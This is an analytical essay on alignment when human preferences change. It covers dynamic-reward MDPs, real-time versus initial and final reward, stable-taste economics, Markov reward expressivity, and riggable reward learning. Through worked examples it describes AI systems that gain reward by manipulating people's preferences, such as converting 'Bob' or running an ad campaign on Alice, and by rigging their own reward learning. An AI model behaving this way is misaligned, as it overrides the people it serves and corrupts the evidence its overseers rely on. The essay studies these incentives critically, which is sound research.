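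Carroll and colleagues admit that a DR-MDP also doesn't determine what to do until someone chooses a rule. They prefer it because its notation keeps every reward function's evaluation of every step. For example, it can record what a person who isn't being manipulated thinks of a future in which he is happily manipulated. An augmented model could use that evaluation only if the modeller wrote it into the single reward function.

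### When every self agrees

The problem with Bob is partly that his two selves disagree, but maximizing real-time reward can also mean rejecting a policy that every self prefers. Suppose the AI has three steps, and at each step it can either wait or permanently shift the person from θ₁ to θ₂. She starts with θ₁, and repeating the shift has no further effect on θ.

| Reward function | Wait | Shift |
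|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | −1 |
| θ₂ | 100 | 99 |

Shifting her scores 1 point less than waiting under either reward function. Over the three steps, a policy that never shifts her scores 0 under θ₁ and 300 under θ₂, while one that shifts her once scores −1 and 299. Both selves think the AI should never shift her, so the problem isn't normatively ambiguous.

Real-time reward also gives 0 to never shifting, because she keeps θ₁ throughout. If the AI shifts her on the first step, θ₁ judges that step and θ₂ judges the next two:

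−1 + 100 + 100 = 199.

So the AI should do the one thing that neither self wants.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example in which the influence is reversible. The original self assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced self assigns 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Doing nothing returns the person to her original θ at the next step. Over three steps, leaving her alone scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. To get the higher score, the AI has to keep acting against the wishes of both selves.

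The result assumes that rewards from different reward functions can be compared. Adding a constant to all of one function's rewards doesn't change which policy it ranks highest over a fixed number of steps. If we subtract 100 from both of θ₂'s rewards, waiting gets 0 and shifting gets −1, so waiting still scores 1 point higher under θ₂. But real-time reward is now −1 for a single shift and 0 for never shifting, so an AI maximizing it would wait.

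Bob's case is just as fragile. If we subtract 100 from influenced Bob's rewards, he gives −200 to being left alone and 0 to exposure. Neither Bob's preferences change, so influenced Bob still wants exposure at every step, and the problem is still normatively ambiguous. But constant influence now earns −100 over any horizon, while doing nothing earns 10H, so real-time reward no longer favours converting him.

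Adding rewards from different selves therefore makes sense only if the rewards are comparable. A difference of 10 points has to matter as much under one θ as under another, and a reward of zero has to mean the same thing under both.

People's choices may not provide this information. Under Boltzmann rationality, adding 100 to the reward of every option doesn't change the probability of each choice, so an AI that learns each reward function from choices made under that θ can't recover the constant, however many choices it observes. It could ask Bob for ratings, but a rating of 100 from him might mean something different after he joins a community of enthusiastic conspiracy theorists.

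### The case for adding up welfare

Defenders of real-time reward can reply that comparisons like this are ordinary. People know that a week with the flu is worse than a week at the beach, even if their moods were very different. If reward measures how well someone's life is going at each moment, the 100 under θ₂ is a fact about her welfare, and subtracting it would make the model wrong. An AI that never shifts her to θ₂ would then avoid losing one point but leave her at 0.

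Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this reading of their example, in which agreement between a person's selves may not be enough to decide the matter and the AI should perhaps move her towards higher reward. They think the AI should respect her autonomy instead, since any comparison between her selves that she considers important ought to appear in her reward functions.

A defender of the welfare view can also argue that the agreement may be an artefact of the model. θ₁ gives waiting a reward of 0 whatever θ the person has at the time, so it can't represent a wish to have θ₂. Suppose θ₁ is depression and θ₂ is recovery. Someone who is depressed may well want to recover, and a model in which both selves oppose treatment leaves this out.

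That would be a good reason to improve the model. If the modeller includes her mood in the world state s, both reward functions can score the days when she is well more highly, and both may then favour treatment. The AI doesn't need real-time reward to recommend it. The disagreement remains only if she understands how much better she would feel and still objects under both θs. In that case, anyone who wants the AI to go ahead has to say that her welfare should override what she wants both before and after treatment.

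Real-time reward also requires that welfare can be added up over time. Philosophers dispute this, as they dispute whether welfare can be compared between selves. Carroll and colleagues mention Griffin's 1986 criticism of the "totting-up model" of well-being. They accept sums in the rules they study but try to remain neutral on comparability. Even if both assumptions hold, an AI would need to measure welfare accurately, and clicks are a poor measure of it.

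Another defence is that the numbers in Bob's example must be wrong. If conversion were really so bad for natural Bob, he would score it far below −100, and maximising real-time reward would mean leaving him alone. Over ten steps, constant influence earns his score for the first exposure plus 900, while doing nothing earns 100, so doing nothing is better if his score is below −800.

Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may choose his score to get the result he wants, influenced Bob may do the same. He could raise his score for exposure from 100 to 200, natural Bob would then have to go below −1,700, and neither would have a reason to stop. A supporter of real-time reward can agree that such extreme reports are strategic and still insist that each Bob should honestly report his welfare at that moment.

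But natural Bob can object more strongly to a longer conversion without exaggerating. His own reward function gives −100 to every step of exposure, so he sincerely scores ten steps at −1,000. Real-time reward counts only the first −100, because it leaves out his opinion of the later steps. He could correct for this by putting the whole −1,000 into his first report. However, influenced Bob also has opinions about steps he doesn't live through, and could demand the same correction. The dispute is then about whether a self's opinion should count at times when the person no longer holds it. Using real-time reward assumes that it shouldn't.

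*Constructive Alignment* makes the related criticism that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, it can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that gains their approval by shaping what they want.

### Stable tastes in economics

Economists had a similar debate decades earlier. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no arguing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should explain behaviour without assuming that tastes change or differ much between people. They argued that when someone's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices, income, knowledge or skills. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) call this a "state-dependent framework" in an experimental study that borrows the title.

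One of the original examples is that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. The obvious explanation is that their taste for music has grown. Stigler and Becker instead use a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation that the person enjoys and Z is everything else. She produces appreciation from her time t_m and her stock of musical knowledge and skill S_m, a form of what they call consumption capital:

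M = M(t_m, S_m).

The stock depends on her education and on how much music she has appreciated in the past. As it grows, an hour of listening produces more appreciation, so each unit takes her less time and she consumes more. The utility function stays the same.

The stock plays the same role as θ in the augmented state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of music is worth 1 to a beginner and 2 to anyone who has already spent an hour listening, while an hour of television is always worth 1.5. Over three hours, music is worth 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and television 4.5, so a beginner with that much time should start with music. As in Bob's case, an early loss brings about a change that makes later steps more valuable.

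Most people would approve of the plan for the music lover and object to the one for Bob. One difference is that the music lover chooses her own musical education, knowing how it will change her, while the AI carries out its plan for Bob against his wishes. Another is that her stable utility function arguably represents what she wants throughout, whereas the modeller can combine Bob's two reward functions into one even if neither the earlier nor the later Bob accepts the result.

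Stigler and Becker also apply the model to harmful addictions. Heroin produces euphoria, but past euphoria reduces the stock that helps to produce more of it. The user therefore gets less from each dose, and may take more heroin while enjoying less euphoria. One testable prediction is that if demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its cost, a rise in the price of heroin should have relatively little effect on how much addicts use.

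According to Stigler and Becker, someone who takes heroin after correctly anticipating all its effects has higher utility than she would if others prevented her. This follows from assuming that she has a single utility function and maximises it. By "harmful" Stigler and Becker mean only that past use reduces the stock, not that taking the drug is unwise. If she later wishes that someone had stopped her, the model can't treat her regret as a separate standard for judging her choice, because it has only one utility function.

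They treat advertising the same way. An advertisement makes a household believe, correctly or not, that a product provides more of something it already wanted, such as prestige. In the model, this lowers the effective price of prestige and leaves tastes unchanged. This may predict sales well, but it would be a dangerous standard for an AI, because a household that falsely believed a product was better would count as getting more from it.

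Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an article for the free-market Mises Institute, objects that the theory of stable tastes departs from ordinary speech. If he liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, he would say that his tastes had changed. An economist can always reply that some stock of ice cream knowledge changed instead. But if nobody can measure that stock independently, the theory becomes hard to test.

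Stigler and Becker say that economists should choose between the two approaches by which produces more useful results, and they don't claim to have proved that tastes never change. Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, note that this position can be read as a claim that preferences really are stable or as a claim that explanations with stable preferences are better. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it concerns how to explain behaviour, and two models that predict the same purchases can still differ on whether the person is better off.

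Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, notes that economists use tastes both to predict choices and to judge which arrangements are acceptable compromises between conflicting preferences. A stable utility function with a stock variable might be enough for predicting choices but not for judging compromises.

People also have preferences about their own tastes. In *Changes in Tastes*, McPherson (2018) cites paying for music appreciation classes or for help to stop smoking, and argues that an adequate theory of consumer choice should include such preferences. Stigler and Becker could describe the stop-smoking course as an investment in consumption capital. But a smoker who pays for the course also indicates which desire she wants to be rid of, and an assistant that knew only the current strength of her craving would miss this.

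## Adding the whole history to the state

An assistant with a full record of the smoker's past would know that she had paid for the course. The history state (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t) is such a record. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP with the history in its state can reproduce any rule that scores a whole sequence of events, even if the person's preferences change along the way.

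A trajectory utility, U, assigns one number to a trajectory ξ, which lists the world states, reward parameters θ and actions from start to finish. Real-time reward is one example. Others are initial reward, which scores every step by the θ the person started with, and final reward, which scores every step by the θ she ends up with.

### Turning a trajectory utility into an ordinary MDP

The theorem covers any DR-MDP with a finite horizon H and any U. It states that some ordinary MDP has exactly the same optimal policies. The proof constructs one:

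1. Let the state at step t be the history so far, h_t. Its length shows how many steps have passed.
2. When the AI takes action a_t, the DR-MDP produces s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1} with probability T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t). Add a_t, s_{t+1} and θ_{t+1} to the end of h_t to get h_{t+1}. Since h_t already contains s_t and θ_t, the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so the Markov property holds.
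3. Set the reward to 0 for every step except the last. When the last step completes the history h_H, pay U(h_H). This reward is Markov too, because it depends only on the state that the AI has just entered.
4. Take any policy, including one that looks at the whole history before it acts. It produces each trajectory with the same probability in both problems. The rewards along a trajectory ξ add up to 0 + … + 0 + U(ξ), so the policy's expected total reward in the new MDP equals its expected U in the DR-MDP.
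5. This is true of every policy, so the policies with the highest expected score are the same in both problems.

The published proof gives the reward slightly earlier, when the AI takes its last action. At that point the recorded history doesn't yet include θ_H, the reward parameter that follows the action and is needed to calculate the final reward. Giving the reward after the last transition, as in step 3, fixes this.

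The two-step version of Bob's problem has four possible histories. As before, natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and influence at −100, while influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 and influence at 100.

| What the AI does | Real-time | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing, influence | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Influence, nothing | −200 | −90 | −90 |
| Influence, influence | 0 | −200 | 200 |

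To build the MDP for one of these rules, the modeller uses the rule's column as the list of rewards given at the end. All three MDPs have the same states and transition probabilities, but real-time and initial reward favour leaving Bob alone, while final reward favours influencing him twice. A column that gave a reward of one million for influencing Bob once and then stopping could be used in the same way.

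The theorem therefore shows that any problem with changing rewards can be rewritten as a problem with one fixed reward function, provided someone has already chosen U. Carroll and colleagues say that the rewriting doesn't help with that choice.

Adding the whole history to the state widens the choice of rules. The rules in the table all add up scores for separate steps, and some philosophers doubt that welfare works like that. If the state includes the history, U doesn't have to be a sum. It could rate a life that goes 1, 2, 3 above one that goes 3, 2, 1, although the totals are equal. Carroll and colleagues note that the assumption of additive rewards then carries "no weight".

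### Why the current θ can be too little

Suppose that Bob's problem has five steps, four of them are over, and Bob is natural. Should the AI influence him on the last step? Under final reward, the answer depends on how he got there:

| First four steps | Do nothing on the last step | Influence him on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing four times | 50 | −300 |
| Influence three times, then nothing | −280 | 300 |

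If the AI has always left him alone, natural Bob will approve of five steps of inaction. If it has already influenced him three times, he will look back on those steps with horror if it leaves him natural, and with approval if it influences him again. The world state, θ and the time are the same in both cases, so an AI that sees only these can't tell the cases apart.

After k steps of influence, doing nothing on the last step scores 50 − 110k and influencing Bob scores 200k − 300, so influence is better if k is at least 2. The AI only needs to remember whether it has influenced Bob at least twice, not the order of events.

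An AI that controls all five steps can avoid the problem. Its best plan under final reward is to influence Bob every time, for a score of 500, and it can follow that plan without remembering anything. Memory becomes necessary when chance is involved. Suppose an older system ran the first four steps, and a coin toss decided which of the two rows it followed. A new AI that always does nothing on the last step scores (50 − 280)/2 = −115 on average. One that always influences Bob scores (−300 + 300)/2 = 0. One that remembers what happened and responds accordingly scores (50 + 300)/2 = 175.

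In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues write that optimal policies over a finite horizon have the form π(s, θ, t), which does not include such a memory. This is correct for real-time reward, but the coin toss is a counterexample for final reward.

### How much memory each rule needs

Carroll and colleagues point out that real-time reward needs only the current θ, and they leave the general question to future work. For several of their other rules, the answer follows from the fact that a summary of the past is sufficient if the AI can update it after each step and calculate the reward from it.

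| Rule | Reward | Memory needed besides s_t and θ_t |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | R_{θ_t} at each step | None |
| Initial | R_{θ₀} at each step | θ₀ |
| Final | Total under θ_H, paid at the end | A running total for each θ |
| Natural-shifts | Weighted average of the R_θ at each step | A clock |

(The best policy over a finite horizon may need a clock under any of these rules, because the best action can depend on the number of steps left.)

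For initial reward, the AI stores θ₀ once and never changes it. If everyone starts with the same θ₀, as Bob does in the example, it is a constant and takes up no memory.

Final reward needs more because the AI doesn't yet know which θ will do the scoring. It can keep a total for each possibility:

G_{t+1}(θ) = G_t(θ) + R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), starting from G₀(θ) = 0.

At the end, the agent learns θ_H and receives G_H(θ_H). In Bob's case, the two totals after t steps with k influences are 10t − 110k and 200k − 100t. Both can be computed from a clock and a count of the influences.

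These totals are usually a much shorter record than the history. If every reward is a whole number between −M and M, each total has at most 2Mt + 1 possible values after t steps, while the number of histories can grow exponentially. But if the rewards are arbitrary real numbers, every history might lead to a different total, in which case recording totals instead of histories doesn't reduce the number of states.

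Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the reward parameters that the person might have had by then if the AI had always done nothing, weighted by their probabilities. The modeller can calculate the weights in advance, so the AI needs only to look up the right ones for the current step. (If people start in different conditions, it also needs to know s₀ and θ₀.)

For example, suppose that without the assistant, Alice would still be health-minded in the third week of winter with probability 0.6 and would otherwise have become taste-minded. That week, the rule gives a salad 5.9 and a burger 4.36, the same figures as for the earlier assistant that was 60% confident she was health-minded. The earlier assistant was unsure about Alice's θ, but this one has to use the weights even if it knows her θ exactly.

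### The cost of remembering everything

A full history quickly becomes expensive. In Bob's problem, the world state never changes and the AI's action determines the next θ, so a history is just a list of past actions. There is one possible history before the first decision, two before the second and 512 before the tenth. Over ten decision points, that makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

history states, compared with two augmented states. For final reward, a clock and a count of past influences are enough, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 states. With thirty decision points, there are more than a billion histories but only 465 combinations of clock and count.

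The number of possible histories matters most for an AI that has to learn from experience, since it will rarely see the same long history twice. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

Paying the entire reward at the end makes learning harder too, because the AI gets no feedback along the way. If the modeller can assign a utility u to incomplete histories, the AI can receive its reward in instalments. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set the reward for a step to the change in utility that it causes:

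reward for the step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it).

The instalments add up to the final utility minus the utility at the start. Suppose that under final reward, u is the running total judged by the person's current θ. After three steps of influence, influenced Bob's total is 300. If the AI then leaves him alone, he becomes natural Bob, whose total for all four steps is −290. The fourth instalment is therefore −590, while the same action after three steps of inaction earns 10. Most of the difference arises because natural Bob evaluates the first three steps differently from influenced Bob.

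Changing when rewards arrive is safe as long as every trajectory loses the same amount at the start. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for infinite horizons in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for some function Φ of the state. They show that shaping preserves the ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories if and only if those distributions share the same distribution of starting states. If Φ depended on θ, shaping could change a comparison between a person who started out natural and one who started out influenced.

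### Rules that restrict policies

Carroll and colleagues say they consider only rules that a trajectory utility can express. But two of the rules they compare restrict the AI's policy, and a policy can produce many different trajectories.

The first, constrained real-time reward, maximises real-time reward among policies that keep the probability of every sequence of θs the same as under inaction. If inaction makes one sequence certain, a trajectory utility can enforce this restriction by giving a large negative score to every trajectory with a different sequence. This works for Bob, who would always stay natural under inaction.

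It doesn't work in general. Suppose that if the assistant does nothing, Alice's friends will turn her into either a jazz fan or a folk fan, with equal probability. The assistant can instead buy her a jazz record or a folk record, which will make her a fan of that genre. She currently gives a reward of 1 to either record and 0 to doing nothing, and later events don't affect the reward. The constraint requires a 50% chance of each taste, so the best permitted policy is to choose the record by tossing a coin.

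No trajectory utility makes this policy the only optimal one. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of always buying jazz and always buying folk. If the coin toss is optimal, both of these policies must be optimal too, even though the constraint forbids them.

The second rule is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. It permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among the permitted policies, it selects those that the AI can't improve under one reward function without making them worse under another. For Bob, this leaves only inaction, which initial reward also selects.

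The same difficulty arises in other problems. Suppose plan A scores 3 for one of Alice's selves and −1 for the other, plan B scores −1 and 3, and inaction scores 0 for both. ParetoUD forbids both plans because each is worse than inaction for one self. It allows a coin toss between them because the expected score is 1 for each self. A trajectory utility that adds the two selves' scores gives 2 to the coin toss, but also to each of the forbidden plans.

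A modeller can still use history states with these rules, but must add the restrictions separately. The result is a constrained MDP, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### What Markov rewards can express

Whether memory is needed is also a general question in reinforcement learning. The standard formulation is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much of the past the signal may depend on.

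Abel and colleagues study which tasks a Markov reward can express when nothing is added to the state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

A weekend of dinners illustrates the problem. Suppose Alice will accept a salad on Saturday and a burger on Sunday, or the reverse, but doesn't want the same dish twice. The state contains only the day. Write Sat(x) and Sun(x) for the rewards of serving dish x on each day. The two plans that she accepts have a combined reward of

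[Sat(salad) + Sun(burger)] + [Sat(burger) + Sun(salad)].

The two plans she rejects use the same four numbers, paired differently, so their combined reward equals that of the two she accepts. Both acceptable plans therefore cannot score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the modeller adds Saturday's dish to the state, the reward for Sunday's dinner can depend on it, and both acceptable plans can then score higher.

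Abel and colleagues give an example of an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Its state contains only its coordinates. No Markov reward makes exactly the four acceptable policies best, although adding the previous move to the state would probably fix this.

Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. The researchers sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, Markov rewards could not express some of the sampled tasks. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task in a known finite environment, or shows that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so the designer may need to know where the agent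 will be used.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, look for the exact condition that makes memory unnecessary. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which someone's preferences between gambles can be represented by expected utility. They add memorylessness, which requires that if two futures start from the same state, the past must not affect which of them is better. Preferences meet all these conditions if and only if a utility of the following form represents them:

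u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(the rest), with m(step) > 0.

Each step has its own reward r and a multiplier m for everything that follows. An evening with m = 0.5, for example, halves the importance of all later evenings. The ordinary sum of rewards has m = 1 at every step and requires a stronger axiom.

Final reward violates memorylessness in Bob's five-step problem. His two histories end with the same world state, θ and time, but inaction is better after one and influence is better after the other. No choice of rewards and multipliers over those states can reproduce this difference.

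Bowling and colleagues use preferences over histories without assuming that the environment is Markov. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone give a utility for every history, and hence the reward in instalments described above, but calculating that reward may require remembering the whole history. To get a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step.

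The axiom is easiest to understand without discounting. Suppose a coin toss will give Alice either a week of salads or a week of burgers, and one of the two weeks must begin with an extra evening of leftovers. The axiom requires her to be indifferent about which week gets the leftovers. If eating them first would make her enjoy the burgers less but not the salads, her preferences violate the axiom, and the state needs to include what she ate before.

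A varying discount factor lets the theorem cover more preferences than a fixed one would. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019) with showing that a fixed discount factor can't capture every preference we might consider rational.

Both theorems start with a single preference relation. The axiom of completeness requires this relation to rank any two histories, either one above the other or as equally good. In Bob's case, it must already rank five steps of inaction against five steps of influence, although his two selves disagree about which is better. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to designers who have preferences about what a separate agent does, but the designer must also have a single ranking. A modeller can use these theorems to represent a ranking once someone has settled the disagreement between the two Bobs.

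Some policy rankings can't be expressed as a reward even when the state includes the whole history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for Markov rewards to express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks (modal tasks concern what could happen as well as what does). Adding history to the state helps with some of these tasks but not others, as two invented examples show. A risk-averse rule might deduct 50 if the total reward for the week falls below 20, which the modeller can handle by adding a running total to the state. A multi-objective rule might rank policies by their expected score for whichever self does worst. In the ParetoUD example, plans A and B would then each score −1, and the coin toss between them would score 1. A trajectory utility can't rank the coin toss above both plans, even if the state includes the entire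 past.

Carroll and colleagues cite a more sceptical argument by Subramani and colleagues (2024) that, because Markov rewards can't represent many rankings of policies, there may be reason to doubt that theories of alignment should rest on reward functions at all. Adding the history to the state answers part of this worry, since it allows rewards to depend on the past, but it is unclear whether such rewards rule anything out.

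### Is every policy optimal for something?

Any deterministic policy is optimal for a reward function that gives the AI 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it doesn't. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make this point about policies that depend only on the current state. With the history in the state, the same construction works for policies that depend on the past in any way. For example, an AI that influences Bob only on prime-numbered steps is optimal for some reward function, and so is one that influences him exactly once.

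Finding a reward function for which an AI's behaviour is optimal is therefore no evidence that the behaviour is good for anyone. This is a serious objection to the idea that rewriting Bob's problem as an ordinary MDP resolves the conflict between his two selves. Carroll and colleagues agree that a reward based on the history can "trivially" represent any notion of optimality.

The theorem is still useful despite the objection, because the triviality comes from being free to choose U after seeing the behaviour. Once U is fixed, most policies aren't optimal. Under initial reward, for instance, every policy that might influence Bob is worse than leaving him alone. The theorem then lets a modeller use standard planning methods to find the best policy.

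We might be able to limit that freedom by restricting which differences between histories may affect U. Suppose Alice has one concert ticket and two nephews, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either of them directly. If the only outcomes are "the older one gets it" and "the younger one gets it", expected utility can't represent her preference, for the same reason as in the ParetoUD example. If the state also records whether she tossed a coin, "the older one gets it after a fair toss" can have a higher utility than "the older one gets it because she picked him". It seems reasonable to let U depend on the coin toss, but not on whether the step number was prime.

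Decision theorists face the same problem when they ask whether someone's choices are consistent. Suppose Alice chooses salad over soup, soup over a burger, and a burger over salad. Her preferences seem circular, but she could reply that a burger chosen over salad is a different outcome from a burger turned down for soup. If every such difference counts, nobody's choices are ever inconsistent. The moral philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

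Applied to history states, this would allow a reward that depends on whether the nephews had a fair chance, and forbid one that depends on prime numbers. It would probably also let U distinguish a natural Bob whom the AI has always left alone from a Bob it has influenced for three steps, since he could reasonably care about that difference. It wouldn't determine whether the past influence is a reason to leave the second Bob alone from now on or, as under final reward, to influence him again.

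The restriction won't much help someone who thinks any preference can be rational, because on that view it allows every distinction. An alternative is to separate outcomes only where the person herself cares about the difference, but which differences she cares about may change with θ. On Monday, Alice may think it matters whether eating a burger breaks an earlier promise to herself, and on Friday she may think it doesn't. Recording the promise in the state doesn't settle whether U should depend on it.

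## When the AI can steer what it learns or what people want

Judging an AI by a person's reward functions requires evidence about θ, which the AI usually gathers while it is already acting. If its actions affect that evidence, or θ itself, the AI may earn more reward by changing either one than by serving the person. For example, an assistant that earns reward when Alice says she enjoyed her dinner can order better dinners, but it can also try to change her tastes or what she says.

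### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. They describe a learning process as a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). The agent then maximises the expected value of

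Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h).

As with final reward, what happens along the way determines which function scores the whole history.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function gives 10 points and the doctor one gives 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under either function.

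| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both rows. But the mother's answer puts the child in the banker row, for a reward of 9, while the father's leads to the doctor row and a reward of 1. A child who maximises the learned reward therefore asks the mother. This loses a point whichever row applies, but it lets the child choose the row without changing either parent's opinion.

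Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the probability of each reward function, and the history only provides evidence about those facts. Formally, each possible environment μ has its own probabilities P(R | μ), and

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the reward function that it will learn on average. This means that

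Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R

is the same for every π, and stays so from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable. Which properties the child's process has depends on what the parents might say:

- If they always agree, it is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each of them answers by tossing a separate coin, it is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half either way. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the coins disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
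- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. This is because no policy can change the probability that a correctly updating agent will assign to each environment, averaged over everything it might observe. Conversely, for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same predictions and the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

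However, the construction can produce strange reward functions. In the coin-tossing case, it assigns 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor to the environment where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of banker and doctor to those where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", these average out to the banker function, as they should. But the first function penalises success as a doctor, which neither parent meant.

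An agent can also manipulate an unriggable learning process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. The agent should swap anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

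The researchers also trained agents on a small grid where each step gives a reward of −0.1, money is worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, it gives each career a probability of one half, and the trained agent learned not to ask. It went straight for the money, for an expected reward of 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, although the doctor reward function gives this behaviour only −0.1.

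Their remedy is to make the reward function depend on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function somebody *will* write there in an hour, it can write one itself. But it can't affect what somebody wrote an hour ago, or what somebody *would have* written if the agent had stayed switched off.

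The choice of default determines whose answer counts. In the experiments, the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father, who stood nearer, and expected a reward of 5.2. Judged by the mother's answers, it earned 2.45. If the default had been to walk to the father, the same behaviour would have earned 5.2.

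This kind of remedy also requires the designers to settle a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable.

### A fixed θ and a manipulable person

An assistance game meets the stronger condition in theory. θ is drawn before anyone acts, so it can count as a fact about the environment, and the history is only evidence about it. In the earlier menu example, the assistant is 60% confident that Alice is health-minded. If it shows her the menus, there is a 60% chance that she picks the salad, which raises its confidence to 80%, and a 40% chance that she picks the burger, which lowers it to 30%. Its average confidence afterwards is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before.

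This calculation assumes the assistant's model of Alice's choices is right. In a blog post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects that assistance games wrongly assume people know their own values and act on them rationally, apart from some noise. Suppose the robot's first move can be manipulative, such as a trick, a drug or effective propaganda, and the human then pursues one reward function if the robot makes that move and another if it doesn't. In an earlier post, *Heroin model*, an AI treats the human's preferences as an unchangeable historical fact but manipulates them in practice.

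For example, suppose Alice's assistant can run an advertising campaign that makes her pick the burger on three evenings in a row, whatever her θ. It predicts this effect correctly but interprets her choices as if there had been no campaign. Three burgers would lower its confidence that she is health-minded from 60% to about 3%. It would then expect about 7.98 from ordering another burger, more than the 7.78 it could expect from finding out her actual θ, so it runs the campaign. The campaign doesn't change her θ, so the burger's actual expected value is still 4.36.

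A defender of assistance games can reply that this assistant is bad at statistics. If it used the same model to predict Alice's choices and to learn from them, it would know that she was certain to pick the burger under either θ. Its confidence would therefore stay at 60%, and it would gain nothing from the campaign. This reply is correct, but it requires the model to include every way the assistant's actions affect her choices. Armstrong remarks that if an AI could already identify all its manipulative actions, there would be no problem to solve.

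Even a perfect prediction of Alice's behaviour may not reveal what she wants. Suppose she always picks salad if the assistant leaves her alone and burgers after a campaign. Perhaps she wants salad and the campaign makes her act irrationally, but her choices alone can't confirm this, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017).

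Another explanation is that Alice has wanted the same thing all along, "salad without a campaign and burgers after one". A single fixed θ can express this if rewards can depend on the history. An assistant that is certain of this θ has nothing left to learn, so it isn't manipulating its own learning. But if salad is worth 7.5 without a campaign and a burger is worth 8.2 after one, it will run the campaign. If the modeller subtracts 1 from every reward after a campaign, the assistant won't run it, even though Alice's choices are the same in both models. So although θ never changes, in practice the assistant chooses what Alice will want, and its choice depends on an arbitrary constant.

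### Reward parameters in causal influence diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to show where such incentives come from. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else, while arrows show causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, so a diagram can rule incentives out but can't prove that they exist.

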